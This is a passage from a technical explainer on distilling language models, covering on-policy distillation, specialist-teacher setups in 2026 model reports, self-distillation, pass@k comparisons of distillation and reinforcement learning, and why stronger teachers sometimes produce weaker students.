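The bound on spoiled tokens grows with the square of the answer's length. If the student departs from the teacher once in 10,000 steps, the bound is about 50 spoiled tokens for a 1,000-token answer and about 5,000 for a 10,000-token one. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the agent acts for itself and the expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reaches. Under their analysis, the bound then grows only in proportion to length.

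Lambert cautions that for language models this is more of an analogy. The proof counts each action as right or wrong, while distillation measures the distance between two distributions. A student that writes "Lyon" where the teacher would have written "Paris" differs from the teacher but hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The bound also describes the worst case, but a reasoning model can sometimes notice a dropped minus sign a few lines later and fix it. The argument is a good reason to worry about long texts, but it can't be used to predict how many errors a given student will make.

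### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained. One round goes as follows:

1. The developer picks a prompt. It needs no reference answer.
2. The student writes a response, and the training software records the probability that the student gave each token.
3. The teacher processes the finished response in a single pass, which yields the probability that it would have given each token. It doesn't write anything.
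4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
5. The updated student writes a fresh response to the next prompt.

The usual objective is the reverse KL at each position of the student's text, averaged over prompts and responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

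Computing this exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A cheaper method uses only the token that the student actually wrote, and gives it a score that reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the French example, student A gets +0.39 for writing "Paris", +0.40 for "Lyon" and −3.50 for "Berlin". The average of these scores, weighted by how often A writes each word, is −0.89, the negative of the reverse KL in the table. The single-token method is therefore right on average, but individual scores vary a lot.

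Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Scoring with the teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding tokens. Reinforcement learning with a verifier would have given the whole response a single failing mark, without showing where it went wrong.

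The method needs few prompts because each response carries so much information. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student approximately matched the teacher's score on AIME, the American mathematics competition. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the student to write the prompts. It rewarded questions on which the student and teacher disagreed, provided the teacher still gave substantial probability to the tokens the student was likely to produce. Without that condition, a large disagreement might only mean that the teacher would have written something the student was unlikely to produce.

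The responses have to come from the current version of the student. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The likely reason is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Training on the batch shifts the model a little, so the remaining answers then come from an earlier version of it.

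### What it costs

Alibaba's Qwen3 team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning for a small model that had already trained on teacher-written answers. According to figures Thinking Machines reproduces from the team's report, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0 to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours.

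Thinking Machines then compared the method with further SFT. A student that had trained on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3 scored 60 percent on the same test, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70 percent. The company estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation uses about a ninth of the compute if the teacher's answers already exist, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate them. But nobody ran the larger SFT, and its gains might have stalled before 70 percent.

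In another experiment, the company trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less compute.

This last comparison doesn't show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that once one model has found it, another can learn it with little compute. The Qwen3 figures have a similar limitation, since distillation requires a stronger model that already exists.

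### When the teacher's scores stop helping

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which removes the mismatch between what it trains on and what it writes, but the teacher then has to score text unlike anything it would write. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student began solutions to AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finished them. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. The teacher's probabilities also became flatter, though they stayed much sharper when it continued its own text.

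If the teacher gives every plausible token a similar probability, its scores are a poor guide to which one the student should have chosen. This appears to limit the useful length of training responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, students improved as the maximum length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. To address this, they added a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score across six benchmarks by 2.57 points, and its score on the 2026 AIME by 4.92 points at the longest setting.

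Distillation can fail even on short responses if the teacher and student have learned to reason differently. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, which initially scored 45.4 percent on the 2025 AIME. They trained a copy of it with reinforcement learning to serve as a mathematics teacher, and distilling from that teacher raised the student's score to 51.5 percent. They then replaced the teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. The student finished at 45.6 percent with single-token scores. When the loss used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens instead, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9 percent.

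At the start of training, the reverse KL was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the teacher derived from the student. Ma and colleagues conclude that the outside teacher failed because its distribution was too far from the student's, so the student received mostly penalties. But other projects, including Qwen3, have used larger teachers successfully, so size alone does not explain the failure.

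Nvidia ran into the same difficulty while training a model from several teachers that different teams had developed in parallel. Its report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes a simple fix, which is to run a brief round of SFT on data from the teachers' training before on-policy distillation begins. The student then writes text closer to the teachers' training data, which makes the teachers' scores more reliable. Teacher-written text is therefore still useful as preparation for the on-policy stage. Thinking Machines also started with a student that had already trained on another reasoning model's traces.

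On-policy distillation is also weak at teaching new facts. A student that has never seen a fact will rarely write it, so the teacher can rarely reward it. The synthetic experiments in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested four models on a new procedure and on facts they lacked. Their accuracy rose from near zero to more than 95 percent on the procedure, but never went much above 30 percent on the facts. Where an answer depended on a missing fact, the teacher assigned high probability to the right digits, while the student kept spreading its probability over several candidates.

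Even a reliable score measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the student succeeds. A strong teacher might begin a clever proof that a weak student cannot finish. The method in *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore encourages a teacher's choice only if it would increase the student's expected reward, and discourages it if it would reduce that reward.

### Specialist teachers in the models of 2026

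On-policy distillation became common in 2026 largely because it solved the problem of combining different forms of reinforcement learning in one model, which has little to do with small students. Developers want one model that is good at mathematics, programming, web research and conversation, and each of these needs its own form of reinforcement learning. If they train the model on everything at once, the tasks can interfere with each other, and if they train it on the tasks in sequence, it can lose earlier skills while learning later ones.

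The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a three-stage method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first gave a base model general SFT. It then trained several copies of that model with reinforcement learning, each in a different area. Finally, it distilled these specialists into a single student. The student answered prompts of all kinds, and the relevant specialist scored each response, so the mathematics model scored answers to mathematics problems.

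Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of recent technical reports, found that most labs had settled on teachers with the same base and size as the student. These teachers are better than the student only in their own areas. This arrangement avoids the main difficulty with outside teachers, because all the models share a tokenizer and a starting point.

Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model kept most of what its specialists had learned, with some exceptions:

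| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of the report's 12 benchmarks and lower on the other four. Xiaomi's default method combines the teacher's score with a reward for correct answers, which may help explain how a student could outperform its teachers. The student got worse at creative writing, where the best available teacher was the student itself. Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, later described the method as matching or exceeding the teachers on most benchmarks. Their table for this model has seven benchmarks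 and omits web research and creative writing, which had the two largest shortfalls.

The controlled comparison on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model is more informative, because every method started from the same checkpoint. On a scale where 0 is the starting student's level and 1 is the specialists' level, on-policy distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on all areas at once 0.88, SFT on the specialists' text 0.82, and reinforcement learning on one area after another 0.78. Combining the specialists' parameters directly scored 0.33 or 0.86, depending on the formula.

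The comparison with SFT also offers a rough test of the exposure-bias argument, since both students learned from the same specialists. The two methods scored similarly on mathematics, and SFT led on IFBench, a test of following instructions, by 81.0 percent to 77.9. On-policy distillation had a clear lead only on software repair, at 50.4 percent to 45.8. Those tasks could involve up to 50 turns, so early mistakes should do the most damage there. But Ma and colleagues ran the software benchmark only once for each method, so chance may account for part of the gap.

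DeepSeek went further and dropped the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes distilling more than ten specialists into one model. DeepSeek considers single-token scores noisy enough to destabilise training, so it compared the models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space, because the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek therefore stored each teacher's final internal state at each position and recalculated the probabilities from it when needed.

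Other results suggest that this extra work is not always necessary. Ma and colleagues found that single-token scores did about as well as the 64-token version (0.94 and 0.91) when the teachers came from the same checkpoint as the student. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model distilled from seven specialists with single-token scores and no reward for correct answers. But OvisOCR3, a small document-reading model, did better when training compared several tokens at each position. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the student had 0.8 billion parameters and its teachers had 4 billion, so it may have needed more guidance than a student the same size as its teachers.

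A developer can also cap the penalties. For the second round of distillation described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia replaced the teacher's distribution with a blend of 20 percent teacher and 80 percent student. The blend gives every token at least 80 percent of the student's probability, so the score cannot fall below $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22. Student A's score for "Berlin" would rise from −3.50 to about −0.22.

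*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Zhipu AI used distillation to restore abilities that a model had lost over several successive stages of reinforcement learning. In the last stage of training, versions of the model saved at the end of the earlier stages served as teachers, each on prompts from its own training.

Thinking Machines had shown the same effect on a smaller scale. It trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and chat data, which raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 percent but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought instruction-following back up to 83 percent, and the score on company questions rose further, to 41 percent.

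Nvidia went through the whole cycle twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra, training some of the second round's teachers from the first round's student. It made a science and mathematics teacher of the same size as the student by fine-tuning the student largely on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then adding reinforcement learning. This teacher reached 92.5 percent on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, compared with 84.5 for the student and 88.0 for DeepSeek's model. When the teacher scored the student's work, it passed on skills it had partly learned through ordinary SFT on another developer's output.

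### A model as its own teacher

Specialist teachers the same size as the student each need a separate training run. On-policy self-distillation avoids these runs by using the student itself as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt. Developers of the strongest models have a particular reason to be interested in this method, because they have no better model to use as a teacher.

The company Cursor used this method for Composer 2.5, a coding model that it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. As Lambert describes it, a judge checks the model's attempts during reinforcement learning for problems on a list of common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint into the text at that point. The model then computes its token probabilities with and without the hint, and training moves the probabilities without the hint towards those with it. Eventually, the model should behave as if it had received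 the hint even when it hasn't.

Suppose the model keeps calling a tool that doesn't exist. A hint listing the available tools would make the invalid call much less likely and a valid one more likely. The probabilities change mostly on the few tokens that name the tool, so those tokens receive most of the correction and the rest of the attempt is largely unaffected. An ordinary reward would have reinforced or penalized the entire attempt, including the steps unrelated to the mistake.

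The teacher and student share a tokenizer and all their parameters, so the method avoids the mismatches that make outside teachers hard to use. It depends on the quality of the hints. The judge has to recognise the mistake, and the model must be able to do better once told what went wrong.

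## How much students gain, and what they learn

The first careful measurement of what students gain from a stronger model was discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

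The students improved much less on benchmarks with definite answers, where they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. More imitation data barely helped, while a larger base model helped a lot. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and orderly layout but still got facts wrong, and raters easily missed these errors. Gudibande and colleagues advised developers of open models to build better base models instead of imitating closed ones.

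### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's responses. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, which DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of the students, this way for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model averaged 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, while the student distilled from the same base model averaged 72.6 percent, a difference of nearly eight problems on a 30-problem test. Style can't explain the difference, because each AIME answer is a number that is either right or wrong. But the comparison leaves out the training that went into R1 itself,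 which had 671 billion parameters and had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning.

A trace gives a student more to learn from than a short answer does. For example, the steps for working out 17 × 6 also apply to other multiplication problems, while the answer alone covers only that one.

Base models had also improved since 2023, as Gudibande and colleagues had wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. On average, 60.6 percent of its answers were right, but it solved 97.2 percent of the problems at least once. A model like that has a lot of ability but uses it unreliably, so a student built on it can improve greatly without learning to solve anything new. The imitation models of 2023 probably started with much less ability.

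### Gains on agent tasks in 2026

In more recent work on agents, Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the final OpenThoughts-Agent dataset of 100,000 trajectories, with GLM-4.7 as the teacher. The student averaged 44.8 percent across seven benchmarks, up from 22.8 percent before fine-tuning. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model trained on open data, averaged 40.9 percent after training on 264,000 examples.

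Unlike the gains of 2023, these extended well beyond the tasks that guided the dataset's design. Raoof and colleagues set five of the seven benchmarks aside until they had finished their pipeline experiments. The student's average on those five rose from 24.6 to 46.7 percent, about as much as on the other two. Its score rose from 6.8 to 47.8 percent on MedAgentBench, a set of healthcare tasks, but only from 28.9 to 32.4 percent on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark.

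A much smaller dataset can also have a large effect. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro invent 3,000 tasks on six websites, carry them out and judge the results. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the 2,322 trajectories that passed. Dividing the student's gain by its initial distance from the teacher gives the share of the gap that it closed:

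| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (the six training websites) | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 26% |
| WorkArena L1 (business software) | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
| WorkArena++ L2 (longer business tasks) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |
| MiniWoB (simple web actions) | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 50% |

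The student had trained on the WebArena websites, but not on the test tasks. Its largest gain in points, however, came on WorkArena L1, which uses ServiceNow, a business platform that is not in the training data. Filling in forms and reading tables probably work similarly enough across sites for the skills to carry over. The student closed the smallest share of the gap on the longer business tasks, which combine many such steps.

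On WebArena, the student also matched Qwen3.5-27B, an untuned model three times its size. In one shopping task, the original 9-billion-parameter model used ten actions opening filters and then returned the wrong order, while the fine-tuned student found the right order in two actions.

### Format, reasoning habits and facts

Large gains from a starting point near zero may partly reflect a model learning the format of the task. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 1.5 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.3 percent of an easier set of command-line tasks that Raoof and colleagues also used. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, it should have done better on the easier set. It was probably failing at something more basic, such as issuing commands in the form the testing software requires. After SFT on GLM-4.7's bug-fixing trajectories, it solved 6.7 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 14.8 percent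 of the easier set.

Format is not enough to explain the gains in mathematics. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of it that had been through RLVR. They collected correct answers from both versions to the same set of training problems, then fine-tuned the base model on one collection or the other:

| Model | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
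| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the RLVR version's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RLVR version | 80.9% | 74.8% |

All the answers in both collections were correct, so something other than correctness must have made the RLVR version's solutions better to learn from. Kim and colleagues found no obvious explanation. The solutions were not noticeably longer, and they contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which researchers often take as signs of careful reasoning.

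One skill students may learn from distillation is backing out of dead ends. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical setting, where a model trained only on ideal solutions searches inefficiently. The paper proves that a student can avoid this by training on traces from a model that learned through RLVR to backtrack. The student then has the same bound as that model on the expected number of steps to the answer.

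Lù and Reddy measured how much the teacher's reasoning helps web agents by removing it from the training data. The student started at 31.0 percent on WebArena. It reached 41.5 percent with the reasoning and 33.6 percent without it, training on the same number of trajectories each time. About three quarters of its gain therefore depended on training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its actions.

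Factual knowledge is harder to separate from the rest of what a student learns. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that was already one of DeepSeek's distilled models. They trained one copy with SFT on a larger model's correct traces and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems. They then had a language model classify the errors in wrong answers to ten problems on which both copies had improved greatly.

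The original model made 0.55 major factual errors per wrong answer, such as misremembering a standard identity. The rate fell to 0.32 in the copy trained with SFT and 0.28 in the copy trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning copy never saw a teacher's solution, so it could not have learned the facts from one. Both kinds of training may have made the student better at recalling physics it already knew. But the category also includes misreading the question and contradicting an earlier result, so the decline does not reflect knowledge alone.

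### Whether distillation widens what a model can solve

A student that becomes more reliable on familiar problems is useful, but a student that can solve new ones has gained more. Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its average over $N$ problems is:

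$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With $k = 1$, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, it shows roughly how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
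| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61.3% |

Training has more than doubled the model's accuracy, but problem B is now almost out of reach.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR has this effect in practice. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR version at $k = 128$.

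They then found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@k well above its base model's at every $k$ they tested. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while distillation can add new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

Because a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. If RLVR only made a model's answers less varied, more random sampling should restore its range. Raising the sampling temperature helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

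One explanation is that a model learns nothing from a problem during RLVR when every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that updates driven by easier problems can also make the rare correct solution even rarer. SFT on a teacher's trace avoids this limitation because it trains the student on a correct solution whether or not the student could have found one.

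Kim and colleagues nevertheless doubted that new reasoning patterns explained the distilled model's wider range. They trained a second student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on traces from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, but used only problems the base model had already solved at least once. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60 to 68 percent, but with enough attempts the base model overtook it. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on the 800,000 R1 responses, stayed ahead of the base model. On the 2025 AIME, it reached 70.0 percent at $k = 256$, compared with 56.7 for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts.

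Kim and colleagues also followed the 18 MATH500 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. Their own student lost the ability to solve seven of these, while DeepSeek's lost two and an RLVR version lost three. They concluded that distillation only widens the range of problems a model can solve when it brings new knowledge, and that learning reasoning patterns alone has much the same effect as RLVR.

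The experiment gives only limited support to the first half of that claim, because the two students differed in more than new knowledge. One trained on 800,000 responses and the other on at most 30,000, and only the smaller set excluded every problem that the base model could not solve. More data or harder problems could also explain the result. The AIME difference is four problems out of 30. Yue and colleagues' case for distillation also rests on a single 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family.

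Later work has qualified the claim about reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what a model could solve. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that the result depends on the starting point. Reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

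Small replications don't settle whether reinforcement learning only sharpens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a roughly three-dollar experiment on Qwen3-14B as decisive evidence that it does. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop equivalent to one problem in a set of 30.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and both

For a weak model facing an unfamiliar task, the practical question is whether reinforcement learning can get started at all. Raoof and colleagues compared the options on Qwen3-8B, using their three development benchmarks:

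| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories only | 15.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 21.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing, probably because the untrained model succeeded too rarely to earn many rewards. After SFT, it added 6.6 points. During this stage, the student replaced long loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring the files, making a fix and submitting it.

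The gain from the second stage depended heavily on the source of the tasks. The 21.7 percent comes from the best of eight sources, and the worst gave 14.1 percent, slightly below the SFT model's starting score. The team chose the best source using the same benchmarks, so 21.7 is probably a little too high. On the wider set of seven benchmarks, the two-stage student averaged 27.9 percent after about 15,000 examples, while a student trained with SFT on 100,000 trajectories averaged 27.4. Reinforcement learning can therefore make up for having much less teacher data, although the student trained on 100,000 trajectories did better on SWE-Bench Verified.

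The quantum field theory experiments started from a model that could already reason and solve some of the problems, so reinforcement learning was a realistic alternative to SFT. Woodward and colleagues used the same easy synthetic problems for both methods:

| Test problems | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy synthetic problems | 39.4% | 58.4% | 54.1% |
| Medium synthetic problems | 26.7% | 45.4% | 43.2% |
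| Problems adapted from research papers | 19.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| Problems from textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| TPBench (theoretical physics) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.4% |

SFT was better on problems like those in the training data, but reinforcement learning was better on human-written problems. A student that imitates a teacher may pick up solution methods that suit the training problems, while one that refines its own attempts keeps methods it can apply elsewhere. SFT on the medium problems, or on all the problems together, also carried over better than SFT on the easy ones.

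These results don't fit well with the idea that only distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. On the problems from research papers, pass@5 rose from 33.0 to 39.8 percent after reinforcement learning and slipped to 32.2 percent after SFT. However, five attempts are too few to show which problems a model can solve at all, and the student had already learned from R1.

### Where the gains run out

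Each additional example from the same pipeline tends to help less than the last. In the web-agent experiments, training on 715 trajectories raised the student's WebArena score from 31.0 to 37.0 percent. Doubling that to 1,430 raised the score to 40.2 percent, and adding another 892 raised it only to 41.5 percent. Lù and Reddy expect further progress to require new kinds of tasks or more websites.

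A teacher can also add less when the student already has plenty of good training data. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 939,000 prompts and answers from Tülu 3. The teacher was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on this data. Smaller Llama models then either trained on the same answers with ordinary SFT or learned to match the teacher's probabilities, partly on text the smaller models had written.

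With 10,000 examples, matching the teacher's probabilities beat SFT by up to 5 points, averaged over five benchmarks. The advantage faded beyond about 80,000 examples, and with the full dataset the 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.5 percent with distillation and 51.6 with SFT. Many of Tülu 3's answers came from other models, so the SFT students were also learning from teachers in the broader sense. The experiment therefore measures what this teacher's probabilities add, not the value of synthetic data as a whole.

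Liu and colleagues suggest that the student could gain little more from the teacher because both had been fine-tuned on the same answers. The student was still 15 points behind, so it hadn't learned everything the larger model could do. But the student's average rose by about 4 points, even with the full dataset, when they switched to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a teacher of the same size with much more extensive post-training.

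They also tested tasks with very little data, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions with only 1,100 training examples. A 1-billion-parameter student scored 26.7 percent after SFT, about the same as guessing among four choices, and 38.1 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. When it first trained on 100,000 questions that a large model had written and answered, it scored 70.3. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the three scores were 78.0, 77.1 and 85.7. New questions thus helped much more than the teacher's probabilities on the old ones, especially for the smallest student.

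A teacher can provide useful traces only for questions it can solve, however many a developer generates. Woodward and colleagues point out that a similar limit applies to reinforcement learning on synthetic problems. The student finds its own solutions, but a stronger model wrote the problems and their reference answers, so that model's grasp of physics limits what the student can learn from them.

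A student can't always use a correct trace, either. Woodward and colleagues also fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on correct traces for hard synthetic problems, and it still solved almost none of the hard test problems.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Despite these limits, the students in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) matched or beat their teacher's score on some datasets. The teacher was the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the students were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

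The teacher wrote the training data using detailed prompts that, for example, told it to reason step by step. The students trained with a short prompt and were compared with the teacher when its prompt contained no worked examples. The students had learned to do by default what the teacher did when carefully instructed. This makes them cheaper to run, but it doesn't mean that they exceeded the teacher's best performance.

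Filtering can also make a student more accurate than its teacher, if the student learns well enough from the filtered data. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 60 percent of the time. If it makes three attempts at each, it will get at least one right on $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94 percent, of the problems. A developer who can recognise the correct attempts can discard the rest and train the student on what remains. The training data then reflects the teacher's pass@3, while the teacher's score on a benchmark usually reflects its pass@1.

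This depends on a reliable way to identify correct answers. *ChartVerse* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides one for questions about charts. A model writes the code that draws a chart, and a second model writes a script that calculates an answer from the data in that code. The second model then writes a question to fit the answer. It also tries to answer the question from the code, and the developers discard the question if this answer differs from the script's.

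The teacher, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, sees only the chart image and attempts each question three times. The developers keep the questions it gets right once or twice, which removes any that are too easy or that it cannot solve. Correct traces for most of these questions go into an SFT dataset of about 600,000 examples, and 40,000 of the hardest questions go into a separate set for reinforcement learning.

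The 8-billion-parameter student initially averaged 56.9 percent on the chart benchmarks and reached 62.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Filtered distillation therefore brought it almost level with the teacher, which scored 62.9 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised the student's score to 64.1 percent. That stage used the calculated answers as its guide, so the student could improve without imitating the teacher's solutions.

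The checks account for only part of the gain. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 examples, training on questions and answers generated directly from the images raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 53.9 to 56.5 percent. Using calculated answers raised the score to 57.4, and selecting questions by difficulty raised it to 57.8.

Filtering also does not remove the limit on coverage, because the student gets no training on questions the teacher failed on all three attempts.

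## Why the strongest model is not always the best teacher

When a student gets no training on questions its teacher cannot solve, switching to a stronger teacher often helps. But in 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave the same tasks to a range of teachers and trained copies of the same student on each teacher's answers. In many of these comparisons, the teacher with the highest benchmark scores did not produce the best student.

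### Comparisons that weaker teachers won

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, compared three teachers while building OpenThoughts 3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers from each teacher. DeepSeek-R1 is a stronger model than Alibaba's QwQ-32B, leading by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming benchmark, and by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. But QwQ-32B was the better teacher. Averaged over eight benchmarks, its student scored higher than DeepSeek-R1's by 1.9 points when trained on code questions and by 2.6 points when trained on mathematics questions.

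The results for mathematics questions were:

| Teacher | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 14.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 7.1 |

The student trained on QwQ's answers was well ahead on mathematics and science, but the one trained on R1's was 4 points better at programming. If anything, the comparison favoured R1, because the team had already used R1's answers to decide which questions to include. But a weaker model isn't necessarily a better teacher. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the smallest of the three teachers, was by far the worst.

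When Raoof and colleagues compared five teacher models for the OpenThoughts-Agent pipeline, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on the benchmarks they used but produced the weakest student. Its student averaged 11.9 percent, while the students of the other four teachers averaged between 16.5 and 18.6 percent. Codex's trajectories were still useful, since the student model scored only 2.7 percent before training.

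The other teachers were too close to rank with confidence. The team chose a compressed version of GLM-4.7, which came first when each benchmark had equal weight, but Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher plain average. The experiment therefore shows that one very strong model was a poor teacher, not that teaching gets worse as models get stronger.

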